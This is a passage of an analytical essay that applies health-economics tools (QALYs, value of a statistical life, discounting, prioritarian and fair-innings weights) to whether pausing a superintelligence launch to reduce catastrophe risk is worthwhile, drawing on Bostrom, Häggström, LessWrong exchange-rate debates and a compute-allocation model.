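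Miles thinks this can't explain such a large gap. Some British economists value a year of life at £750,000, and he argues in VoxEU that if this were close to correct, health spending should be a huge share of GDP. He asks why governments would underspend so badly for decades, and why people in Britain spend only about 1.5% of GDP on private care. His argument is a good reason to doubt the highest values but a weaker defence of £30,000, and he accepts that two or three times as much might be reasonable.

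Shulman and Thornley are more dismissive of thresholds. They say that the American figure of $50,000 per QALY has no particular moral significance and that researchers have not updated it for inflation or rising incomes since the mid-1990s. At $100,000 per QALY, the package they propose is worth about $412 billion, only just more than its cost. At $50,000 it would be worth about $206 billion, less than its cost, though they believe that many of its parts would still be worth funding.

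The money value of a year of life doesn't affect a comparison of lives with lives, because it multiplies both sides. It matters once a pause also reduces income. With ordinary lifespans, a constant VSLY and no discounting of later deaths, the pause in the worked case is better than launching now by about $180,000 a person, or 0.39 discounted years of life. Each American could therefore give up about $18,000 a year, a fifth of GDP per person, for ten years and be no worse off. If a year of life is valued at $50,000, the same gain would justify giving up only about $2,000 a year, or 2% of GDP per person.

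The lost income could be far larger than either. If a successful launch immediately raised economic growth from 2% to 10%, it would add an average of 57% of today's income to each of the next ten years. On those figures, the pause would cost more than it was worth even under the way of valuing lives, of the three, that favours it most. This calculation gives an extra dollar the same value however rich people have become, so it exaggerates how much they would lose by waiting.

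## Weighing the old against the young and the badly off against the well off

In the worked case, the ten-year pause reduces the expected life-years of people alive today by about 31 on average. That average combines a very large loss for old people with a smaller gain for most others. An analyst who adds up everyone's years settles the conflict between these groups by assuming that a year matters equally whoever gets it.

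### Who gains from the pause

A person who lives to see the launch has a 90% chance of surviving it if it happens now and 95% if it happens in ten years. Waiting improves someone's odds of living through the launch only if their risk of dying during the ten-year pause is below about 5.3% (1 − 0.90/0.95). Counting the years they would live during the pause raises this limit slightly, to 6.0%.

The next table includes those years. It uses survival rates for 2026 from GeoRank, a statistics website that draws on United Nations life tables.

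| Age today | Chance of dying within ten years | Change in expected years from pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | +69 |
| 20 | 1.4% | +62 |
| 30 | 1.9% | +55 |
| 40 | 3.3% | +36 |
| 50 | 6.7% | −9 |
| 60 | 14.7% | −116 |
| 70 | 31.0% | −333 |
| 80 | 62.6% | −756 |

The risk passes 5.3% at about age 47. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* reports that 68% of the world's people are under 45 and 74% are under 50, so about 70% are young enough to gain from the pause. In the worked case, that is about 5.7 billion of the 8.2 billion people alive. On average, they gain about 55 years each, while older people lose about 230 years each.

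Different groups reach the dividing line at different ages. Worldwide, men reach it at about 44 and women at about 51. Malawian men in 2018 reached it at about 27 and Malawian women at about 39, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Probability of dying in the five year interval following specified age*, a table of national death risks. Newborn boys in Malawi were also above the line, with a 6.5% risk of dying before age ten. In South Sudan in 2010, that risk was 14%. A serious illness can put someone of any age above the line.

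### A majority gains while the average person loses

If people voted purely on their own expected lifespan, the pause would win easily. The median person is 31 and would gain more than 50 years. Children can't vote, but about 58% of adults would also gain. Even a much less effective pause would pass, because half the world would gain if it cut the risk by about 1.3 percentage points. Average expected lifespan, however, rises only if the cut is at least 7.4 points.

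A majority vote ignores how much each person has at stake. A 70-year-old loses almost five times as much from a pause as a 10-year-old gains. Some philosophers, such as T. M. Scanlon, would compare individual complaints instead of adding them up, so that many small gains can't outweigh one person's very large loss. If complaints are measured in expected years of life, this approach favours launching now, because an 80-year-old loses about 756 years from the pause and nobody loses more than about 70 from going without it.

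Economists often defend adding up gains and losses by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers. That defence is weak here. The winners from an immediate launch are the old, who can't give their extra years to the young. They could offer money, and the world might be very rich after a successful launch. But the young need compensation for the risk that the launch kills them, and if it did, nobody would be left to receive the money.

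Another defence is that a health service that favours one age group treats each person alike over a lifetime, because everyone is young and then old. This does not apply to an AI launch, which happens only once, so someone who is 80 when the world decides to pause never faces that decision at 20.

The best remaining argument for the average is that someone who didn't know their age, and cared only about expected years, would want to maximise it. That is a reasonable test of impartiality. But an analyst who relies on it can't also say the pause is bad for most people, because in the worked case most people benefit.

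### Priority to the worse off

Bostrom argues that prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, favours an earlier launch. People who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. The old and the sick are also less able to wait for a safer launch.

Giving priority to the worse off is separate from the idea that each extra year is worth less to someone who already has many. Bostrom uses the example of giving away a hundred dollars, which usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one. Even if the rich person had run out of cash and needed a taxi home, so that both would benefit equally, a prioritarian would still rather give the money to the poor person. An analyst who has used a curve for risk aversion can therefore add priority for the worse off without double counting, provided the curve is based on people's choices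 about their own lives.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, and that this strengthens the case for hurrying AI development. One possible objection is that poor countries have younger populations, which can wait longer. But a baby born in one of the richest countries may expect to live over 25 years longer than a baby born in one of the poorest, and the youth of poor populations only partly offsets that difference.

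For a ten-year pause, though, the relevant comparison is the share of each population that will die within the decade, not the average number of years left. That share depends heavily on how many people are already old. Visic gives the share of people aged 65 or over as 30% in Japan and 2.6% in Malawi. At current death rates, roughly 13% of Japanese people would die during the pause, compared with 5% or 6% of Malawians. The average Malawian would gain about as many years of life as they lost, while the average Japanese person would lose some 90 years overall. On lifespan alone, giving priority to poor countries would therefore favour waiting, although a Malawian faces a higher risk of death than a Japanese person of the same age and has more to gain from an end to poverty.

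Bostrom also judges who is worse off by their situation without superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead judge this by how each life turns out. The worst-off people would then be the children who die in a catastrophe after living only a few years, whereas most of those who die during a pause have lived 60 years or more.

If doubling a lifespan is equally valuable at any length, then living to 20 instead of 10 matters as much as living to 1,400 instead of 700, and the two options in the worked case are almost equally good. Giving even more priority to people whose lives are short would favour the pause. Prioritarianism therefore supports an early launch only if the analyst gives priority to people with poor prospects rather than to those whose lives turn out worst.

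### Four ways to count a lifespan

Someone's age can make them seem fortunate or unfortunate, depending on which years one counts. Bostrom considers four possibilities.

| What makes someone better off | Who is worse off | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years left | Mostly the old | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| A longer total life | Depends on future medicine | Probably earlier in rich countries |
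| Reaching about 70, with little value in years after that | People who may not reach 70 | Much later |

Basing priority on the years people have left favors the old, who already have a large stake. In the worked case, if changes for people over 47 count double, no ten-year pause is worthwhile, even one that removes all the risk.

Counting the years already lived has the opposite effect. The pause becomes worthwhile once a year lost by someone over 47 counts for less than about 57% of a year gained by someone younger. Bostrom thinks this way of counting is mistaken. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill both at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to say that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely because they have lived fewer years.

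The example is persuasive, but it doesn't closely resemble a pause. Both patients will die at 30 without the dose, whereas the 80-year-old in the choice about AI has already lived 50 years longer than that.

Comparing people by total lifespan avoids the problem in the example, because both patients have the same total lifespan. It is harder to say which age group this favours. GeoRank's figures imply that, if death rates stay as they are, the average 80-year-old will live to 88.5 and the average 30-year-old to 78, because the 80-year-old has already survived the risks of earlier ages. That would make the young worse off, but they will also benefit from decades of medical progress. Bostrom extrapolates recent trends in rich countries and finds that people of about 80 have the shortest total lifespans, which would give older people priority overall. He is unsure about poor countries, where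 many children die early.

A cure for ageing that arrived without superintelligence would make the difference much greater. If it came in 30 years, people with less than 30 years left would miss it and be far worse off than those who lived to receive it. A prioritarian who counted total years would then have a stronger reason to launch superintelligence early for the sake of the people who would otherwise miss the cure.

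### Fair innings and the full cup

*Intergenerational Equity* (Williams 1997) describes the "fair innings" argument, which is well known among health economists, for giving the young priority. It holds that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, such as 70 years, and that anyone who gets less has been cheated, while anyone who gets more is living on borrowed time. In the version that the philosopher John Harris discussed in 1985, a health service shouldn't prolong old people's lives at the expense of people who have not yet had their innings.

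Williams wanted to measure an innings in years of good health, so a 70-year-old who had been ill since childhood might still have a claim. He also didn't treat 70 as a strict cut-off. According to *A fair test of the fair innings?*, a study of how people set priorities in healthcare, his approach balances differences in lifetime health against how much good a treatment would do.

Harris also gave the case against favoring the young. Everyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the same thing, the rest of their life, and no one knows how long that will be. On this view, a 75-year-old who wants to live has as strong a claim as anyone.

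Bostrom distinguishes fair innings from what he calls the "full cup" view. Fair innings is about fairness between people, so the normal span would rise if people commonly lived to 500. The full cup view holds that after about 70 years, more years add little to a person's own good, just as a full cup can't hold more water.

Taken literally, the full cup reverses the result of the worked case. If only years before age 70 count, a 30-year-old can expect about 38 of them with the pause and 36 without it. Everyone under 70 gains, and people over 70 are unaffected because none of their remaining years count. On average, the pause would be worthwhile even if it didn't reduce the risk at all, because a catastrophe in ten years would destroy fewer years that count than a catastrophe now.

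A successful launch would still improve the quality of the years before 70. If it raised average health from 0.85 to 1, people over about 36 would lose slightly from the pause. But the pause would be beneficial on average, because the gains to the young would outweigh those losses.

Bostrom rejects the full cup because he thinks it rests on confusing age with the problems that now come with it. People in their eighties often face pain, loneliness and failing abilities, so it is no surprise if some feel they have had enough. If a superintelligence restored their health, and their friends and families could also expect to live for centuries, he sees no reason why their years should stop being valuable. Even today, many very old people are reluctant to give up any of the time they have left, as the study of hospital patients over 80 found.

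One reply is that the value of a life depends partly on what happens in it. Someone who has grown up, worked, loved and perhaps raised children has already had most of what people miss by dying young, however healthy they are. Their death at 80 could therefore be much less of a loss than a death at 20, even though another century of life could still be valuable to them.

Another reply is that even if an 80-year-old's extra years are just as valuable as anyone else's, it might be fairer to secure 70 years for everyone before offering anyone 1,400. But supporters of this "fair innings" view have to decide which lifespan counts as normal. By today's standard, the catastrophe would deprive young people of a fair share of life, while the pause would deprive hardly anyone of one. If a successful launch made 1,400 years normal, everyone who died waiting for it would also have been deprived of a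 fair share.

The full-cup view also justifies the pause only if years after 70 are worth almost nothing. If each is worth even 5% as much as a year before 70, the two options are about equal, because a successful launch offers so many of those later years. Bostrom's argument therefore doesn't require a 300th year to be as good as a 30th.

### How health services weight severity and age

Some health services already give certain patients' QALYs extra weight. Since 2022, NICE in England has compared the QALYs a patient can expect under existing treatment with those of a healthy person of the same age and sex. If the patient loses at least 12 QALYs or at least 85% of the healthy person's total, NICE multiplies the QALYs from a new treatment by 1.2. If the loss is at least 18 QALYs or at least 95%, the multiplier is 1.7.

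These weights give no priority to old age itself. A healthy 80-year-old has lost nothing compared with other 80-year-olds, so NICE's method doesn't support Bostrom's grouping of the old with the sick. The weights would also do little to distinguish deaths during a pause from deaths in a catastrophe. Extinction gets the top multiplier because it takes 100% of everyone's remaining QALYs, but an illness that is about to kill someone gets the same multiplier.

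In the 1990s, the DALY's designers weighted years of life by age. They gave a year at age 25 about 1.5 times the standard weight and a year at age 80 about half, partly because young and middle-aged adults look after everyone else. Critics objected to valuing people by their social role, and researchers dropped the weights in the 2010 edition of the global disease study. The old formula gives a year at age 200 about 1% of the standard weight, so it works much like a full cup. In the worked case, it would favour the pause even if people lived 1,400 years.

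Surveys suggest that the public gives the young more priority than counting life-years would. In the early 1990s, Maureen Cropper and two colleagues asked about 3,000 American households to choose between programmes that saved people of different ages. The median respondent considered saving one 20-year-old as good as saving seven 60-year-olds. According to GeoRank, a 20-year-old has about 57 years left and a 60-year-old about 22, so life-years alone would give a ratio of less than three to one.

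A seven-to-one ratio would clearly favour the pause if applied to deaths in the worked case. But the respondents were presumably imagining 60-year-olds with ordinary lifespans, so we can't infer from their answers how they would choose if the 60-year-old could also live for another 1,400 years.

### Killing 97% of people so that 3% can live longer

The reader who found the error in Bostrom's table of delays also raised a moral objection to his calculation. Suppose someone could give 3% of people 1,400 more years by killing the other 97%. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, so a metric that only adds up life-years would favour the killing, even though most people would find it monstrous.

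In life-years, this deal is identical to launching superintelligence with a 97% risk of killing everyone. The critic argues that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the launch worse, because the deal leaves survivors, so if the deal is horrible, the launch must be too. Choosing the survivors by lottery, or sparing whole groups of family and friends, would make the deal fairer or kinder but not acceptable.

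The objection also applies at lower risks. In the worked example, launching now is equivalent to killing one person in ten by lottery so that everyone else can live for 1,400 years.

Bostrom replied that his simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even when the numbers are the same. A lottery also gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which matters to some egalitarians.

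The point about killing has some force. People accept cars and new medicines that will predictably kill somebody, but they would not accept a lottery that executed the same number. Still, a company that launches a system it thinks has a 10% chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing progress. The point about equality is weaker. Taken alone, it would make killing everyone better than killing 97% of people, since there would be no survivors who were better off than the dead.

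The deal shows that a favourable total of life-years can't justify an action by itself, because the people who lose their lives get nothing from the years that others gain. It doesn't show that adding up life-years is useless. The same objection applies to the old people who would die during a pause, so it is a reason for caution about both pausing and not pausing.

### Consent and concern for other people

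One way to respect people who stand to lose is to ask for their agreement. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers whether AI companies need the informed consent that doctors must get from patients. He concludes that the medical rule doesn't transfer well. Giving every person a veto would block all large projects, but without such vetoes some people will bear risks they never accepted.

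He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks neither condition is met now, although he cites polls suggesting that a majority in the West would like to slow AI development.

If people could veto a delay as well as a launch, individual vetoes would also block a pause. An 80-year-old has reason to object, since they will probably die before the delayed launch. Defenders of the pause can answer that stopping someone from imposing a risk requires less consent than imposing it. This answer seems right when the risk is large and the benefit small, but it is harder to defend to the 80-year-old.

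Consent to one release would not cover every later one. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. If companies accepted a 2% risk with each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after about 35 releases.

A vote would also reflect more than voters' own lifespans. In his attack on Bostrom's paper, Häggström argues that most people don't pursue only their own future wellbeing. He was 58 when he wrote it, an age at which the average person worldwide loses from the pause, yet he strongly opposes hurrying, partly because he cares about future generations. He considers it paternalistic to say that people like him are confused about what they really want, and he rejects such paternalism when it would mean a high risk of killing everyone.

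Bostrom expects the effects of people's concern for living relatives to roughly cancel out. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers. If society also gives priority to the old, their concern for younger people gets extra weight, which slightly favours a later launch.

The effects may cancel in a total and still change the result of a vote. In the worked case, a 30-year-old gains 55 years from the pause, while each of their 60-year-old parents loses 116. If the 30-year-old cares about each parent a quarter as much as about themselves, the parents' losses outweigh the 30-year-old's gain, and the 30-year-old should vote to launch now. A 70-year-old who cares about a 10-year-old grandchild as much as about themselves would still want to launch now, because the pause would cost them 333 years and gain the child 69. It would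 take five such grandchildren to change their mind. Concern for parents could therefore remove the majority for the pause, unless voters also cared about people not yet born or valued their first few decades much more than the centuries after them.

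## Choosing between metrics and reporting the result

The ten-year pause in the worked case would win a vote among adults who cared only about their own lifespans, but it lowers average life expectancy. An analyst can use more arithmetic to find which assumptions produce this conflict, but not to remove it. The table compares the main metrics on the same choice between launching now at a 10% risk and launching in ten years at 5%. Each row counts only people alive today unless it mentions later generations.

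| Metric | Better option | Break-even risk cut |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, or one VSL for everyone | Launch now | 8.1 points |
| Life-years, if success gives 1,400 years | Launch now | 7.4 points |
| Life-years, if success adds 20 years | Pause | 1.1 points |
| 1,400-year lives, discounted at 3% | Tie | 5.0 points |
| 1,400-year lives, discounted at 5% | Pause | 2.8 points |
| QALYs at 3%, health rising from 0.85 to 1 | Launch now | No cut is enough |
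| Life twice as good after success, at 3% | Launch now | No cut is enough |
| DALYs from deaths, standard lifespan | Pause | 2.9 points |
| Constant VSLY, ordinary lifespans, no discounting | Pause | 2.9 points |
| Only years before age 70 | Pause | None needed |
| 1,400-year lives, with later generations worth as much again | Pause | 3.5 points |
| Total view, with Bostrom's 2003 estimate | Pause | About a millionth of a point |

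The pause comes out ahead in seven rows and launching now in four, but that tally means nothing, because anyone could change it by adding three more discount rates. Naming a metric also settles little, since the break-even cut under "life-years" ranges from 1.1 to 7.4 points depending on what AI medicine can do.

### An order for the choices

The analyst should first establish who can pause, for how long, and what happens if they don't. Bostrom says that his models don't imply any particular policy, because nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives and attempts to change the date have other effects. For example, a finding that ten years would be too long doesn't help a company that can hold back a model for only four months.

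The next choice is whose welfare counts, because the answer can make later choices irrelevant. With 1,400-year lives and no discounting, the pause is better once the value given to later generations reaches about 44% of what present people gain from success. Even if life becomes twice as good and the discount rate is 3%, the threshold is about two and a half times that gain. An analyst who is confident that later generations count for far more than this can skip most of the argument about QALYs.

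For everyone else, the next question is how much longer and better a successful launch would make people's lives. The answer is a forecast, so it belongs with the other forecasts, where medical experts can challenge it. Choosing a discount rate and deciding how to treat risk are worth doing only after this forecast is made.

The analyst can now calculate the break-even cut and compare it with the cut in risk that safety researchers expect from the pause. Suppose they expect between three and six points. Across that whole range, pausing is worse than not pausing by the count of deaths and better at a 5% discount rate, so better risk estimates would not change either verdict. They would matter a great deal at a 3% discount rate, because the break-even cut is then 5.0 points, which falls within the range. The comparison therefore also shows whether it is better to spend the next month studying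 the risk or arguing about the metric.

### Exchange rates people have defended

Some people skip the metrics and say directly how much risk a year of delay has to remove. Grace (2025), in *Winning the power to lose*, argues that people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down are mostly on the same side, since both want to be alive and to have a great future, and that they mainly disagree about the facts. In the LessWrong comments, Matthew Barnett replied that his disagreements with others often come down to values as well. Commenters went on to defend required risk reductions per year of delay that differ by up to a factor of 500, which supports his point.

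Logan Riggs proposed the highest figure, one percentage point for each year of delay, using the same comparison of deaths that Barnett and Nanda discussed. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, pointed out that this holds only if people not yet born count for nothing, and Riggs agreed. He also noted that someone who cared mostly about their young children would accept a delay for 0.1 points, or possibly 0.02, because children are very unlikely to die in any given year.

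Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put his rate at about 0.1 points. Most of that reflects the danger that a war, a pandemic or another shock during the delay would leave the world handling AI less well. If the only harm from waiting were the deaths of people who would otherwise have been saved, he would accept a delay for just 0.002 points.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought 0.1% was far too high for society. He would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner, and he guessed that society would endorse something closer to 0.01%. When Greenblatt explained that his figure included outside shocks, Habryka agreed that it made sense.

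The next table converts each rate into a ten-year requirement. The last column shows the weight later generations would need, in the worked case with 1,400-year lives, to give the same break-even cut.

| Required cut per year of delay | Required over ten years | Weight on later generations, relative to present people's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point (Riggs) | 10 points | None; stricter than counting present people's life-years |
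| 0.1 points (Greenblatt, all costs) | 1 point | About 6 times |
| 0.01 points (Habryka, for society) | 0.1 points | About 70 times |
| 0.002 points (Greenblatt, deaths only) | 0.02 points | About 340 times |

The pause in the worked case removes half a point a year, so it fails at the first rate and passes easily at the others. Riggs's rate is a little too strict even for someone who counts only deaths, because a one-year pause in the worked case breaks even at 0.75 points. The only metric in the first table that has a higher first-year threshold than Riggs's rate is the one on which life becomes twice as good, at 2.0 points.

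The figures in the last column can reflect forecasts as well as ethical views. Greenblatt's two figures differ by a factor of 50 although his values are the same in both, so most of his 0.1 comes from a forecast about wars and governments. An analyst who used the 0.1 and added a separate allowance for those risks would count them twice. Both of his figures are for existential risk, which he distinguishes from extinction.

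Barnett thought common sense was closer to 1 point than to 0.1. People spend heavily on healthcare and very little on preventing extinction, and he took high government debt and falling birth rates as further signs that they care mostly about the living. Greenblatt objected that people also spend very little on stopping ageing. Barnett answered that much ordinary medicine for old people is in effect a way of slowing ageing. Greenblatt mostly accepted this but still thought that people care more about children living full lives than about old people living much longer.

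Spending is weak evidence of how much people care about preventing extinction. A person can buy heart medicine and benefit from it, but one person's money does almost nothing to prevent extinction, so someone who cares a great deal may still spend nothing on it. Greenblatt also suspected that people would treat speeding up by a year for an extra 0.1% risk very differently from declining to slow down by a year to remove a 0.1% risk. If he is right, surveys that describe the same trade in these two ways will produce different exchange rates between time and risk, so an analyst should ask both questions.

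### What health economists can offer

Health economists usually choose a metric to suit the decision. They use QALYs to divide a fixed health budget, a VSL to judge safety rules, and DALYs to compare diseases across countries. A pause in AI development is most like a safety rule, but regulators write safety rules for small risks, whereas the choice of a launch date affects deaths from every cause.

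These habits reflect a long dispute about what a government should try to increase. Economists called welfarists want to respect people's own preferences, so they measure a benefit by what the people affected would pay for it. Extra-welfarists object that this gives more weight to the rich. They also argue that voters created a health service to produce health, so it should measure health directly.

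When used to judge a pause, the welfarist approach covers everything people care about, including their grandchildren, their incomes and their dread of an AI catastrophe. It works badly when nobody could afford to pay for the protection, and when the people with most to gain haven't been born. Measuring health directly treats rich and poor alike, but it leaves out the wealth and freedom that supporters of a launch hope for. The extra-welfarist argument also depends on the decision-maker having a mandate. A health ministry has a mandate for health, but no institution has one to decide when the world should launch superintelligence, so somebody would first have to define the purpose of the body making that decision.

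Health services have sometimes asked the public to help set the weights. In 2003, NICE in England asked its Citizens Council, a panel of thirty members of the public, how age should count. After hearing evidence, the panel concluded that health should not be worth more at some ages than at others, although age could matter when it predicted how well a treatment would work. The American households that valued one 20-year-old as highly as seven 60-year-olds were answering a quick survey. The countries and questions differed, but the contrast suggests that people may give age less weight after discussing it.

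A similar panel on AI could be useful without producing exact weights. In the worked case with 1,400-year lives, it would only need to find out whether people value later generations at more or less than 44% of the present population's gain. The panel could also consider whether a 20-year-old should take priority over an 80-year-old when both might live for centuries, a question the age surveys didn't include.

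### When the analyst is unsure which view is right

Many people find both the person-affecting view and the total view partly convincing. One response is to multiply the value of a pause under each view by one's credence in that view (the probability that it is correct) and add the results.

Weighting the total and person-affecting views by credence requires a common unit, but neither theory provides a way to compare a year under one with a year under the other. If a year counts the same under both, a future as large as Bostrom's 2003 estimate decides the matter in favour of the pause, even for someone who gives the total view a credence of one in a trillion. The person-affecting view would then have no practical influence, so this approach would not take both views seriously.

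Another method scores the options separately under each view, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. This works better with more than two options, so the next table returns to pauses that begin once the dangerous system exists, using Bostrom's illustrative rates of safety progress. For the total view, the table uses only the chance that humanity survives the launch.

| Length of pause | Expected years for present people | Chance that humanity survives the launch | Average score with equal credence |
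|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,260 | 90.0% | 11 |
| 3.6 months | 1,300 | 93.0% | 64 |
| 1.3 years | 1,314 | 94.8% | 89 |
| 6.3 years | 1,279 | 96.0% | 73 |
| 10 years | 1,245 | 96.2% | 50 |

The 1.3-year pause is best for present people and close to the best for survival, so it is clearly the better choice with equal credence. It remains better until the total view has more than about 70% of the credence, after which a 6.3-year pause is better.

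The scores depend on which options are on the list. Suppose we add never launching, which gives present people 40 years and, if no other disaster occurs, a 100% chance that humanity survives. The scale for present people then runs from 40 to 1,314 years, so the 35-year difference between a 1.3-year pause and a 6.3-year pause barely affects the scores. The longer pause now wins once the total view has about 20% of the credence instead of 70%, even though never launching doesn't win at either level. An analyst who uses this method should fix the list of options first and check whether dropping one changes the answer.

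A moral parliament avoids putting the views on a common scale. Each view gets imaginary delegates in proportion to the analyst's credence in it, and the delegates bargain over many decisions at once. This allows deals that a single sum would miss. For example, delegates for the total view might get their ten-year pause by agreeing to spend heavily on medicine in the meantime. In the worked case, the pause would leave present people no better or worse off overall if deaths during it were about 28% lower than expected.

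The parliament is better for finding compromises than for calculating an answer. The delegates are imaginary, so the analyst has to decide what they would accept, and the result can depend on the voting rules. Still, asking what each view would want in return for losing is useful, and a government could make the deal on medical spending.

### Reporting risk and cost separately

An analyst can also choose not to convert everything into one number. Gan does this in a model of a company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. In his main policy, the company puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path some months late. Because its computing power has grown in the meantime, it can keep to that path with a smaller share, leaving more for safety or customers.

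These are his results if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes:

| Policy | Risk of losing control | AI services lost over five years | AI services lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | None | None |
| 7.5 months of safety research first, then 40% of computing power for safety | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |
| 12 months first, then the usual 5% for safety | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |
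| 12 months first, then all spare computing power for safety | 2% | 13% | All |

Over five years, the policy in the third row loses more service than the one in the second and leaves more risk, so anyone can reject it without deciding what a point of risk is worth. Over two years, it loses slightly less service, so the choice depends on what a point of risk is worth. The horizon matters so much because services grow very quickly in the model. At full speed, their value over five years is almost 14 times their value over two.

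Choosing between the second and fourth rows still requires a value judgment about whether six points of risk matter more than about 9% of five years' services. Reporting risk and services in separate columns makes that judgment visible and leaves it to the reader. But any decision-maker who picks a row implicitly trades one against the other, even if no one writes down the exchange rate.

For the choice in the worked case, the table also needs a third column for people who die waiting for better medicine, because Gan's service figures don't count them. If AI would have saved everyone who dies during a twelve-month delay, the delay would lead to about 68 million more deaths.

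Setting a limit on risk can also involve a hidden judgment. Gan's scenario caps the danger at just under 5% a month for the whole industry. Over the 30 months allowed, a company could stay within that cap and still leave up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. His policies carry far less total risk because they keep the danger well below the cap for most of the period. A report should therefore give the total risk over the period alongside any monthly figure.

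Health economists have a similar practice. In 2016, the Second Panel on Cost-Effectiveness in Health and Medicine, an American expert group, recommended that studies report results for both the health sector and society as a whole. It also asked for an "impact inventory", a list of effects, including those outside healthcare. For a pause, the inventory could list deaths by age, the chance of extinction, lost income and effects on later generations, followed by the break-even cut under each metric.

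The headline can then include the conditions it depends on, as in this example: "With a ten-year pause that cuts extinction risk from 10% to 5%, people alive today would lose an average of 31 expected years of life, assuming success gives them 1,400. The pause would be worthwhile if later generations count for at least 44% of present people's gain, or if success adds fewer than about 86 years to a life."

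### Mistakes that change the verdict

Some disagreements about a pause come from errors in the calculation. Most of these show up quickly if the analyst tries an extreme input.

| Mistake | Effect in the worked case | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting 1,400 years to people who die during the pause but an ordinary lifespan to people killed in a catastrophe | The deaths during the pause cost 116 years per person, against 4 for launching now | Raise the risk of launching now to 100% and see whether launching still wins |
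| Crediting 1,400 years only to people killed in a catastrophe | The pause wins even if the risk stays at 10% | Set the two risks equal and look for the reason if the pause still wins |
| Including the risk of dying in both the model and the discount rate | At 3%, the break-even cut is 5.0 points, when it should be about 5.7 | List what the discount rate is made of |
| Stopping the count before the delayed launch | Over five years, the pause appears to save 500 million lives | Move the end date past both launches |
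| Treating every loss of control as the death of everyone | If half of such losses kill everyone, a five-point cut saves as many lives as a 2.5-point cut in extinction risk | Check the definition behind each estimate |
| Choosing the metric after seeing the result | Any verdict in the first table becomes available | Apply the same metric to an unrelated decision |

The first mistake is easy to make because the figure of about 40 years comes from life tables for people alive today, and the figure of 1,400 comes from forecasts of AI medicine. Compared with never launching, people killed by AI lose about 40 years each. Compared with a successful launch, they lose 1,400, and so do the people who die waiting. An analyst can use either comparison but has to use the same one for both groups. Otherwise, a launch certain to kill everyone, with 40 years lost per person, would look better than a pause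 followed by a perfectly safe launch, with 116 years lost per person.

Double counting in the discount rate is harder to see, because official rates are often given as a single number. The British Treasury built one percentage point for the risk of catastrophe into its standard 3.5% rate. An analyst who uses that rate in a model that separately includes extinction risk may count some of the same risk twice.

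Choosing a metric to fit the answer is the hardest mistake to prove, because a surprising result can also be a good reason to change the metric. In 1990, Oregon ranked treatments for Medicaid, its health programme for people on low incomes, by cost-effectiveness. The draft list ranked capping teeth above removing an inflamed appendix. Officials replaced it with a list that gave more weight to saving lives and to the values people had expressed at community meetings.

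They were right to do so, and they also had to apply the new method to hundreds of other treatments. Someone who changes metrics over AI should likewise apply the new metric to other decisions. Counting only years before age 70 when judging a pause implies that a health service should stop paying to extend the life of anyone over 70. Someone who gives a distant year the same weight as the next one when judging a launch should do the same when judging nuclear waste. The simplest protection is for the analyst to record the metric, the discount rate and the population before anyone supplies the risk estimates, and to publish the original result alongside any later revision.
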